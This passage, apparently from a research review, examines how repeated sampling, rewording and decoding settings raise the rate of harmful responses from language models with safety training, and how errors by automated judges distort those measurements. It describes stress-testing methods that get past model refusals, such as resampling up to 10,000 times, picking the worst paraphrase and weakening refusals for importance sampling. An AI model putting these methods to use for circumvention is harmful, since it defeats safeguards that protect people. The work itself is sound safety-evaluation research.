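They tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges, which makes twelve combinations. For each combination they drew 10,000 samples per request to establish the true rates, then pretended to have only 100. The forecasts of ASR@1,000 missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. The baseline missed by 12.04 points. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller error of 1.25, but its abstract and results table agree on 1.66.)

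The baseline was easy to beat. It puts each prompt's observed share of harmful responses, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a prompt gave no harmful response in 100 samples, p is 0 and the baseline predicts no harmful response at any N. Some of these prompts have a true rate that is above zero but too small to detect in 100 samples, and much of the improvement comes from accounting for them.

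The Beta assumption passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two, where unusually many prompts had p near zero or one. The forecasts were still off by at most 2.3 points in the two combinations that failed. The largest error, 6 points, was in the marginal one. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge a tendency to underestimate.

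The method can also estimate how many samples are needed to reach a target rate. Using 200 samples per prompt, they predicted that reaching an ASR of 95% would take 466 attempts in one case, and the true figure was 484. In two other cases they predicted 382 and 197, and the true figures were 320 and 223. Under their formula, risk grows more slowly when α is small, although they say it grows rapidly. Shrinking a gap of 25% to 5% takes about 77 times as many samples when α is 0.37, and about 7.5 times as many when α is 0.8.

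With a fixed number of responses, testing more prompts can be more useful than sampling each prompt more times. In simulations with 10,000 total responses, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten samples on each of 1,000 prompts. This makes sense if the spread of p across prompts governs the curve, since a tester learns about that spread mainly by testing more prompts.

### When the gap falls exponentially

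Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a formula that covers both power laws and exponentials. It depends on the safest prompts. Let q be the lowest harm probability that any prompt approaches, and let μ = −log(1 − q). If the share of prompts very close to that limit follows a power law with exponent ν, then for large N

gap ≈ constant · e^(−μN) · N^(−ν)

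When some prompts have a chance of harm arbitrarily close to zero, q and μ are zero, and only the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues remains. When even the safest prompt has some chance of harm, the exponential factor eventually dominates. With q = 0.01, that factor is 0.37 at 100 samples and 0.00004 at 1,000, so by then almost every prompt has produced at least one harmful sample.

Under training A, every prompt has p = 0.005, so the gap between the many-sample rate and 1 is 0.995^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. Training that makes a group of prompts almost perfectly safe, as B does, prevents this exponential decline over any practical number of samples.

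Halder and colleagues sent harmful requests to open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with and without added attack text. Without the attack text, the curves were close to power laws. As the attacks grew stronger, both ν and μ tended to increase and the gap shrank faster. They built a theoretical model from the physics of disordered magnets that produces the same two regimes. They describe its agreement with the language models as qualitative.

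These experiments varied the attack, not the training. The models came from different training pipelines, and Halder and colleagues state that their study does not show how vulnerability depends on how a model was trained. In some of the plotted curves, their code could not resolve gaps below about 0.1%, where an exponential and a steep power law would be easiest to tell apart.

Biroli disputes what a bend towards an exponential shows about a model. A test list is finite, so its average gap is a sum of finitely many exponentials. Once every prompt but the hardest has almost certainly given a harmful response, the gap is (1 − p)^N for that prompt, divided by the number of prompts. The gap must therefore eventually become exponential on any list where every p is above zero, even if the model's behaviour over all possible requests follows a different law.

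To test this, Biroli drew 10,000 responses for each of 400 harmful prompts from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and computed the curve for random subsets of the prompts. Each subset followed the same curve as the full list until the subset's hardest prompt began to dominate it. This happened at a larger N in larger subsets, as expected if the exponential came from the size of the list.

The exponential's onset also depended on the judge. It appeared at about 100 samples with the more lenient of two automated judges, but had not appeared by 10,000 when the stricter judge scored the same responses. Biroli's fit put the stricter judge's onset at about 20,000. On the hardest prompts, nearly all of the lenient judge's flags were false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags some share of the responses to every prompt gives every prompt an apparent p above zero, which is enough to produce an exponential.

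Biroli's evidence does not settle the matter for the strong attacks that Halder and colleagues studied, because Biroli used random changes to the prompts and says the model does not describe optimised attacks like theirs. Such an attack could well leave every prompt with a substantial p. The two mathematical accounts agree for a fixed list of prompts but differ on whether a measured exponential would persist if the tester kept adding new ones.

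### A slope that changes with N

Biroli also rejects the fixed exponent of Schaeffer and Feng. In Biroli's model, p is approximately log-normal, so its logarithm follows a bell curve across prompts. A bell curve has far fewer extreme values than a power law, so prompts with tiny harm probabilities are rarer than under a Beta distribution.

In the fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the natural logarithm of p has a mean of −4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. This puts p below 1/100 for about 45% of prompts, below 1/1,000 for 7.7%, and below 1/10,000 for 0.3%. The share of prompts falls by a factor of about six between the first two thresholds and about 25 between the last two. Under a power law, the two factors would be equal.

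Since the gap at N roughly follows the share of prompts with p below 1/N, it shrinks faster and faster on a logarithmic scale. The local exponent, which is b measured over a short stretch of the curve, grows for large N roughly in proportion to log N divided by the square of the standard deviation. Biroli measured it for the same model under both judges:

| N | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
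| Lenient judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Strict judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Ten times as many samples would leave 47% of the gap if the exponent stayed at 0.33, but only 13% at 0.89. A single hard prompt does not explain the rise in the exponent, because no prompt accounted for more than half of the gap up to 5,000 samples. A Beta distribution also gives a rising exponent at first, but that exponent levels off at α once N is well above β, whereas the one here was still rising at 3,000.

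Biroli then fitted the competing laws to data with N up to 100 and compared their predictions with measurements up to 10,000, using two Qwen models and three ways of labelling harm. The log-normal law's predictions of the gap were off by an average factor of 1.04 to 1.23, depending on the case, compared with 1.25 to 1.94 for the Beta law and 1.4 to about 20 for a plain power law. The log-normal law also did better than the Beta law on prompts left out of the fit.

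These results favour the log-normal law, but the evidence is limited. Biroli's fit used 300 responses to each of 100 variations of a prompt. That is 30,000 responses per prompt, more than the 10,000 in the run it predicted, so the fit tests the curve's shape but doesn't save samples. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, made their forecasts from 100 responses per prompt. Biroli also describes the rival Beta forecast without the anchoring to a measured gap that gave Feng and colleagues their best results.

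The two papers also measure error differently. Feng and colleagues measure it in percentage points of ASR, and Biroli uses the ratio between the predicted and true gap. If the true gap is 2% and the forecast is 4%, the ASR forecast is wrong by only two points, but the forecast number of prompts on which no attack has yet succeeded is wrong by a factor of two. The Beta law can therefore predict ASR@1,000 accurately enough and still describe the hardest prompts poorly. If the exponent does rise with N, a fixed exponent will underestimate ASR at large N, as most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts did.

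On a second list of 200 prompts, the laws were much harder to tell apart. Under the two stricter ways of labelling harm, 86 and 135 of the prompts produced no harmful response in 1,950 attempts, and every method predicted the gap to within about 10%. When most prompts on a list have not yet produced a harmful response, the measured curve gives little information about its far end.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent b in two ways, by fitting a straight line to the curve of the average and by fitting the distribution of p first. On synthetic data with a known exponent, fitting the distribution gave about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line fit. On the real data the true exponent was unknown, so they could show only that the two estimates were close when both used all the samples.

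In most of these measurements, the prompt also varied between attempts, so a law that fits them may not hold for a user who sends exactly the same prompt 10,000 times.

### What the laws imply for training

If training multiplies every prompt's p by the same small factor c, the new rate at N samples is about the old rate at cN samples, because (1 − cp)^N is nearly equal to (1 − p)^(cN) when p is small. With c = 0.1, reaching any given rate takes about ten times as many samples, however p is distributed across prompts.

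Under a power law, training that multiplies every p by c multiplies the gap between ASR and 100% by c^(−b) and leaves b unchanged. If b is 0.37 and ASR@1,000 was 90%, a tenfold cut in every p widens the gap from 10% to about 23%, so ASR@1,000 falls to about 77%. Further samples then shrink the gap at the same proportional rate as before.

To change the slope, training has to bring p close to zero for a larger share of prompts. If it squares every p, for example, a prompt at 0.1 goes to 0.01 and one at 0.001 goes to 0.000001. The share of prompts below any small threshold then follows a power law with half the old exponent. If the exponent b falls from 0.8 to 0.4, taking ten times as many samples shrinks the gap to 40% of its size instead of 16%.

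Feng and colleagues also consider prompts with p exactly zero. If these make up a share s of the list, ASR@N levels off at 1 − s. Training B does this in the idealised example, with s = 90%.

| Law | Every p cut tenfold | More prompts moved close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (Schaeffer and colleagues, Feng and colleagues) | Gap larger by a factor of 10^b, same exponent | Smaller exponent, or a ceiling if p reaches zero |
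| Power law or exponential (Halder and colleagues) | Any exponential sets in after about ten times as many samples | No exponential if some prompts approach perfect safety |
| Log-normal (Biroli) | Same curve, shifted to ten times as many samples | Wider spread, and an exponent that rises more slowly |

Under the log-normal law, a wider spread raises the ASR at small N when the median is the same. For example, two models might both have a median p of about 0.0009, with a standard deviation in the logarithm of p of 0.5 for one and 2 for the other. The narrow model has an ASR@1 of 0.1% and the wide one about 0.65%, because a few of the wide model's prompts have a high p. But by 10,000 samples, 99.6% of the narrow model's prompts have drawn a harmful response, compared with 88% of the wide model's. Biroli concludes that a developer worried about very large numbers of attempts may do better with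 a wide spread, even though a few prompts will then draw harmful responses easily.

A developer who tunes training to lower ASR@1 will tend to work on the wrong prompts for lowering ASR@1,000. Suppose the chance that a single sample is harmful is 0.5 for 10 prompts and 0.01 for another 90, which gives an ASR@1 of 5.9%. Making the ten worst prompts perfectly safe cuts ASR@1 to 0.9%, but ASR@1,000 is still 90%. Making the other 90 perfectly safe instead only cuts ASR@1 to 5%, but it brings ASR@1,000 down to 10%.

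Under the idealised formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, training cuts the odds of harm by an amount that depends on how much less reward a harmful response earns than a harmless one. If that gap is the same for every prompt, training shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. The slope changes if the gap is larger for prompts that are already fairly safe, and the spread of p widens if the gap varies randomly between prompts. Biroli's fits to one model with and without chat training show a lower typical p and a wider spread, so the change was more than a uniform cut.

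## What repeated sampling of open-weight models finds

Most of the experiments behind these laws changed the prompt between attempts, but Angell and colleagues kept it the same. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, worded plainly and without any trick, to five open-weight models and drew 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1. All five are "instruct" models, which their developers have trained to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. A judge model scored the responses, which numbered more than 15 million.

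### Ten thousand responses to each request

The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful response under greedy decoding, and the share that got at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples.

| Model | Developer | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 1.6% | 63.9% |
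| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the greedy test, the last four models gave harmful responses to only five, five, three and one of the 313 requests. With 10,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to about three quarters of the requests, and even Olmo-3-7B did so for more than one in six. Across the five models, the share of requests that drew a harmful response rose by a factor of 6 to 60.

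A response can count as harmful without giving full instructions. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B warned that making fake identity documents is illegal, then offered general steps "for educational purposes". The judge gave this response 0.75, the lowest score that counts as harmful. The judge probably flagged some of the other responses by mistake.

In the same table, models with lower greedy rates also had lower rates after 10,000 samples, which is good news for safety training. The only two that changed places, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had the same greedy rate. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to 82% of the requests. For each of those requests, 10,000 samples without a harmful response put p, the chance that a single sample is harmful, below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. Model size doesn't explain the range, since Olmo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are all about the same size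 but ended at 18%, 64% and 74%.

The greedy rates poorly predict how large the differences will be after repeated sampling, though. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy rate is about a tenth of Llama-3.2-1B's, but after 10,000 samples its rate is three quarters of Llama-3.2-1B's. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 differ by only two requests on the greedy test, which could easily be chance, but by 47 percentage points after 10,000 samples.

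Five models are also too few to establish a rule. They differ in data, architecture and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of safety training on any of them.

Angell and colleagues also report rates at 100 samples for three of the models, on a subset of 100 requests:

| Model | 100 samples (100 requests) | 10,000 samples (313 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 74.0% |
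| Phi-4 | 5% | 27.1% |

The two columns cover different lists, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate overtakes Qwen2.5-7B's after about 1,000 samples. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have more requests with p above about 1/100, which soon produce harm. Llama-3.1-8B has more with p between 1/100 and 1/10,000, which would produce harm only for a persistent user. Llama-3.1-8B is therefore preferable if the concern is casual retries, and Qwen2.5-7B if it is automated scripts. Phi-4 is safer than both at either number of samples, and its rate rose by fewer points.

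### More samples or different settings?

The first table compares one greedy response with 10,000 responses at temperature 1, so some of the increase could come from the higher temperature rather than the number of samples. Other experiments separate the two effects.

Nguyen and colleagues varied only the number of responses per request. They sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. With one response per request, the harm rate was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 50% under a language model that applied StrongREJECT's criteria, and 100% under a search for refusal phrases, which also counts incoherent text as harmful. The increase occurred despite fairly ordinary cut-offs on improbable tokens (a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 40).

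A p of about 0.02 on half of the requests, and of zero on the rest, would be roughly consistent with both StrongREJECT-based results.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 decoding settings. The rate of harmful single responses stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 was much more sensitive to the settings, rising with temperature and with looser cut-offs.

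This happened because a higher temperature spread the risk over more prompts. Many prompts that had often produced harmful responses did so less often, while others went from practically no chance of producing one to a small chance. The average p barely changed, but more of the prompts could now produce a harmful response within 49 samples.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that changing the decoding settings alone does little, and that the large increases in harm come from combining varied output with many samples. Repeated sampling therefore probably accounts for much of the rise in harm that Qi and colleagues measured when they changed the decoding settings.

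Without any attack, Llama 2-7B gave at least one response that counted as harmful to 83% of the prompts on another list of 160, within 50 samples at temperature 2. This figure overstates the danger, because some of the supposedly harmful prompts are innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 prompts from each of four test sets, changing one variable at a time. At temperature 1 with no cut-off, the many-sample rate rose steadily with the number of responses on all four sets. With the number of responses fixed at 64, the rate rose with temperature and the top-p threshold.

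These results suggest that most of the increase in Angell and colleagues' table comes from the number of samples, but that the number would have mattered less at a temperature near zero, where successive responses are nearly identical. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that sampling also raised the measured success of deliberate attacks by up to 37 percentage points for the same computing budget.

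### Estimating a rare probability from 500 responses

Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, and that is still too few to measure the rarest harm. If the probability of a harmful response is 0.0001, estimating it to within about 10% would take around a million responses.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events, to get an estimate from far fewer samples. They altered each model's internal activity to weaken its refusals, which made harmful responses common. They then sampled from this unsafe version and corrected for how much more likely it was than the original model to write each response.

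The correction is a weight. For a response x, let P(x) be its probability under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the unsafe one. Both are products of token probabilities, so anyone with the model's weights can compute them. The estimate from k responses is

p ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the judge finds the response harmful and 0 if not. The formula works because the unsafe model produces x with probability Q(x), and multiplying by P(x)/Q(x) leaves P(x), the frequency with which the original would have produced it.

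For example, suppose the unsafe model gives harmful responses half the time, and each of them is 5,000 times as probable as it is under the original model. Each harmful response then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A sample of 500 responses contains about 250 harmful ones, so their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives p = 0.0001. A tester who instead sampled 500 responses from the original model would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

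In practice, the weights vary more. If the unsafe model rarely writes a kind of harmful response that the original occasionally gives, those responses have very large weights. Most sets of samples will miss them and underestimate p, even though the method is correct on average. The ideal sampling model would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original does. Every weight would then equal p, and one response would be enough. Building that model would require already knowing p, so the aim is to approximate it.

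Angell and colleagues had three ways to bring the unsafe model closer to the original. They could weaken refusals by a smaller amount, blend the two models' probabilities at each token, or use the unsafe model only for the first few tokens and let the original finish. With the last method, the probabilities after the switch are the same in P(x) and Q(x) and cancel out, so the weight depends only on the tokens before it. This method should suit models whose first few tokens determine whether they refuse. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the combination of settings for each model.

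They then compared estimates from 1,000 weighted responses with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the two agreed for most requests. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and that 500 responses are enough for probabilities of around 0.0001. It also worked on harmless but leading questions, where the unwanted behaviour was flattery or made-up facts instead of dangerous advice, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where that behaviour was rarest.

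The check is weakest for the smallest probabilities. It leaves out requests that produced no harmful response in the 10,000 ordinary samples, because they provide nothing to compare with. Even with ten harmful responses, the 95% range for the true p runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. For some requests the method gives values as low as 5 × 10^-12, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm. Such a figure is best read as "very small" rather than as a measurement. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to models that developers offer only as a service.

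### The same request in other words

With a cheaper estimate of p, Angell and colleagues could compare each original request with its 25 paraphrases. Grok-3, a model from the company xAI, wrote the paraphrases but refused to do so for four of the 313 requests. For two of the remaining requests, the estimated harm probabilities were as follows:

| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 paraphrases |
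|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior over their gender | Phi-4 | 5 × 10^-12 | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Llama-3.1-8B needs about 5 million tries at the second request to reach a 50% chance of harm, but only two or three when the request is replaced with its worst paraphrase. The paraphrases mostly keep the meaning, so a user could write one by accident.

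The highest of 25 uncertain estimates will tend to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the worst paraphrases by sampling directly from the original models. With 100 responses each, on the subset of 100 requests, they found harmful responses for these shares:

| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

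Using the worst paraphrase increases the harm found about as much as taking 100 times as many samples. For Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, 100 responses to the worst paraphrase drew harm on as large a share of requests as 10,000 responses to the original wording, which drew harm on 27% and 64% of the full list, respectively. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was somewhat smaller than with 10,000 responses to the original. A tester needs the estimates to pick the worst paraphrase in advance, but without them could draw 100 responses to each of the 25 paraphrases. That takes 2,500 responses per request and would find harm on at least as many requests as the worst paraphrase alone.

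So a very low p for one wording is weak evidence that a model will refuse the request in general. But with the worst paraphrases, Phi-4's rate was still about half that of the other two models.

### What five or twenty samples can find

Few testers can collect thousands of responses per prompt, so some researchers have studied how much they can learn from a few. Larsen collected 20 responses from each model to each of 876 prompts, five at each of four temperatures. The label changed at least once across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

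Part of this instability comes from the label for partial compliance. The average instability over the four models is 24.9%, but it falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as full compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The instability is also concentrated where people might disagree about the harm. Larsen calls a request's labels unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share the most common label. This was true of 89% of the 112 requests that involved copyrighted text and none of the 15 about self-harm.

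Qwen3-8B refused most often, in 92.5% of its responses, but it also had the highest share of prompts whose labels changed between samples, at 27.7%. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused least often, at 78.5%, and had the lowest share of such prompts, at 18.4%. Gemma's more stable labels don't make it safer under repeated sampling, because a model that always complied would also have perfectly stable labels.

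Larsen also measured how well a few responses from Llama 3.1 8B match the most common label among all five at the same temperature:

| Responses used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

With the temperatures pooled, the label from one response matched the most common of a prompt's 20 labels for 92.5% of prompts. Using three responses raised this to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for a benchmark and at least ten for deciding whether to release a model.

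These numbers are reasonable for measuring what a model usually does but too low for finding its worst response. A prompt with 19 refusals and one fully compliant answer counts as a refusal here, and a test that reports "refusal" matches the reference, even though a user who tried 20 times got what they wanted.

Larsen looks at repeated attempts separately and finds that 454 of 3,504 prompt-model pairs, or 13%, had at least one fully compliant response among the 20. For half of those pairs, the expected wait for a compliant response was two tries or fewer, and 69% would yield one within five. The sample size limits which prompts these figures can include. With 20 responses, the lowest measurable rate above zero is one in 20, so no expected wait can be longer than 20 tries. A prompt with a 0.001 chance of compliance per response would show no compliance in 20 responses 98% of the time and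 drop out of the calculation. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that many prompts are of this kind.

The same limit applies to *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026), which used one to five responses per prompt from very small models. The weakest was DistilGPT-2, an early text predictor without chat training, and the others included a Gemma model and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Luo and Gowda judged the responses using simple rules based on refusals and instruction-like text. Models with stronger safety training had lower harm rates at every number of responses. For every model, the rate rose most over the first few responses, and Luo and Gowda conclude that about three per prompt reveal most of the harm that a practical test would find.

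Luo and Gowda's numbers are small, so the levelling-off is hard to confirm. With three responses per prompt, the Gemma model's rate was about 2%, and the paper's analysis of successful outputs includes only four from that model and 16 from DistilGPT-2. Luo and Gowda note that estimates become less stable as harm becomes rarer.

Even if the curve flattens after three responses, it may not stay flat. Prompts with a high p produce harm almost at once. Each extra sample then adds little, but over thousands of samples these additions can total more than the early gains. In Angell and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B, going from one greedy response to 100 samples added roughly nine percentage points, or about a tenth of a point per sample. Going from 100 to 10,000 added less than a hundredth of a point per sample, but about 63 points in total. A tester who stopped at three or five responses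 because the next seemed unlikely to reveal anything new would have missed most of the requests that the model eventually answered harmfully.

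## How judge errors grow with the number of samples

Each extra sample gives the judge another chance to flag harmless text by mistake, and one such flag is enough to count the request as a failure. Some or all of the rise in ASR@N could therefore come from the judge's mistakes rather than from harmful outputs by the model.

### A harmless model with an imperfect judge

Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the chance that it flags a harmless response. If a model never gives harmful responses and the judge's errors are independent, the formula for real harm applies with f in place of p, and the test reports an ASR@N of

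1 − (1 − f)^N

A judge with f = 0.001 correctly labels 99.9% of harmless responses, but it would give this harmless model an ASR of 0.1% with one sample, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000.

If the model does sometimes cause harm and the judge catches a share t of it, the judge flags a response with probability tp + f(1 − p), which is close to tp + f when p is small. Missed harm does limited damage to the measurement. A judge that catches half of the harm doubles the number of samples needed to reach a given rate. False flags are worse, because once f is well above p, the curve mostly measures the judge. Suppose f is 0.001, the judge misses nothing, and training cuts p tenfold on every prompt:

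| | True ASR@1,000 | Measured ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (p = 0.0001) | 9.5% | 66.7% |
| After training (p = 0.00001) | 1.0% | 63.6% |

The training removed nine tenths of the risk, but the test shows almost no improvement. Judge errors can therefore hide a real benefit of training as well as exaggerate the danger.

The formula gives an upper limit when f varies between prompts. If all the judge's errors fell on a tenth of the prompts, they could add at most ten percentage points to the ASR, however many samples were drawn.

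### What human readers found

In the Llama 2-7B test by Nguyen and colleagues, the ASR after 100 samples was 100% under a search for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under StrongREJECT's criteria, the strictest of the three. An informal check by hand gave about 42% and largely confirmed the successes counted under StrongREJECT's criteria. This check matters because nobody had validated the strictest judge in this setting, and a false-positive rate of only 0.7% per sample would produce an ASR of 50% even if no response were harmful.

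Biroli did a more formal audit of the run that produced four million responses from the smaller Qwen model, 10,000 for each of 400 prompts. The lenient judge was IBM's Granite Guardian, and the strict one was a classifier built for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts and excluded 37 as uncertain. A response counted as harmful if it gave the requested content, even partially or in a degraded form.

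| Judges' verdict | Responses in the run | Harmful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only the strict judge flagged it | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Only the lenient judge, 20 hardest prompts | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only the lenient judge, other prompts | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Neither flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting by group size, 14% of the samples the lenient judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the strict judge flagged and 88% of those both flagged.

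The last row complicates the objection, because the judges probably missed most of the harmful responses as well as raising many false alarms. If 3% of the unflagged responses were harmful, the judges missed about 120,000, roughly four times as many as they caught in total. That estimate is based on three responses, but even the low end of its 95% range is about 40,000.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem on a larger scale. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged and found only 22% harmful. (The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but its counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless.) The responses came from four open-weight models under plain requests and several attacks. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated attempts had the highest attack success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest after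 it.

The title refers to four other judges, which were right only slightly more than half the time on a balanced selection of these responses. They may do better on a model's ordinary output, because the selection contains only responses that had already triggered one judge and so leaves out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But a many-sample result depends on responses like the ones selected.

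### Does a stricter judge settle the matter?

One reply to the objection is that stricter judges lower the curve but don't flatten it. Biroli's data seem at first to support this. The strict judge flagged about 0.3% of responses, compared with 4.4% for the lenient one, but by 10,000 attempts it had flagged at least one response for 395 of the 400 prompts. For 361 prompts, both judges had flagged at least one response in common.

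However, the strict judge makes mistakes too. The audit implies about 2,300 false flags from it in four million responses, so f is about 0.06%. Counting only responses that both judges flagged leaves about 640 false flags, or 0.016%. The next table gives the ASR that these errors would produce on their own if they fell evenly across prompts:

| Labels | f | Errors alone, N = 100 | Errors alone, N = 1,000 | Errors alone, N = 10,000 | Measured, N = 10,000 |
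|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 3.7% | 98% | about 100% | about 100% | 100% |
| Strict judge | 0.06% | 6% | 44% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Both agree | 0.016% | 2% | 15% | 80% | 90.3% |

At 10,000 attempts, the strict judge's errors could account for the entire measured rate. Even when both judges must agree, errors could account for most of it. The result is much more reliable at 100 attempts, where the curve Biroli fitted to the strict judge's labels gives an ASR of about 20% and errors explain at most 6 points. The reply therefore holds for the early part of the curve, but these data can't establish how high the curve ends. As a rough guide, a many-sample rate is trustworthy only when N is well below 1/f, which is about 1,700 for the strict judge and 6,300 for the two judges together.

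This doubt remains despite the strict judge's overall precision of 79%, because precision differs between prompts. With f = 0.0006 and a judge that misses nothing, 94% of flags are right on a prompt with p = 0.01. Fewer than 2% are right on a prompt with p = 0.00001, and the far end of the curve depends on prompts like this.

The tests by Angell and colleagues, which repeated each request word for word, are less exposed to this problem. Olmo-3-7B's ASR was 17.9% after 10,000 samples, so if errors were spread evenly across requests, the judge's f on that model was at most about 0.00002. At that rate, judge errors would account for at most 18 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74% ASR. This limit doesn't hold if the judge made mistakes more often on Llama's responses than on Olmo's.

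### When the error rate differs between models

In their paper on the robustness of safety evaluations, Beyer and colleagues used two common judges to label 5.27 million responses from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 24 percentage points across models and 25 across attacks. At least one judge must have been wrong, but the comparison can't show which because there were no human labels.

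They also re-examined a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT. The automated judge had underrated the safety of both models, Claude's more than o1's. It rated o1 safe on about 88% of requests and Claude on 79%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

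Safety training can change f. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work that found more false positives on models trained with circuit breakers, a method that makes a model produce garbled text when it starts to give unsafe content. If the judge mistakes garbled text for compliance, this training could lower p but raise f, and the measured ASR@10,000 could rise while the real one fell. Comparing a model before and after training therefore requires the judge's error rate on each version.

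### Checking, combining and correcting

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking flagged responses by hand wherever possible, particularly in tests with many attempts. This takes less work than it might seem from the number of samples, because ASR@N needs only one confirmed harmful response per prompt and a reader can stop at the first. If four fifths of the flags are right, most prompts take one or two checks. The hardest prompts take the most work, because the reader may have to reject every flag.

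Beyer and colleagues point out that human readers also make mistakes. If a reader wrongly confirms 5% of the strict judge's false flags, the combined false-positive rate falls from 0.06% to 0.003%, but errors could still produce an ASR of about 26% at 10,000 samples.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to require two of them to agree. If the two judges in Biroli's audit had made independent errors, both would have wrongly flagged the same response about 0.002% of the time. The audit implies a rate about seven times as high. Requiring agreement also discarded about half of the harmful responses that the strict judge had caught. A larger panel would not necessarily prevent shared mistakes, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of request on which judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with people.

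The third remedy is to correct the figures. In principle, a tester who knows f and t can recover the true rate for each prompt from the share of flagged responses:

p = (flag rate − f)/(t − f)

This works well when p is large compared with f. Otherwise, a small error in f causes a large error in the estimate of p. Suppose the judge catches all harm and flags 0.13% of responses. If f is 0.10%, p is about 0.03%, but if f is 0.12%, p is about 0.01%.

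A tester also cannot reliably infer f from the flags alone. When Biroli added a uniform false-positive rate to the statistical model, the best fit for the lenient judge was about 0.3%, less than a tenth of what the audit implies. On the 20 hardest prompts, the judge's own error rate was about 1.4%. The statistical model could not distinguish prompts that often cause harm from prompts on which the judge often errs.

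Judge errors can also be corrected using precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the ASR by precision, which is reasonable if each prompt has one flagged response but lowers the ASR too much if each has many. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, a prompt with one flagged response has a 22% chance of having produced real harm, and a prompt with ten has a 92% chance. The paper therefore advises collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. But if precision is only 2% on a hard prompt, ten flagged responses give an 18% chance.

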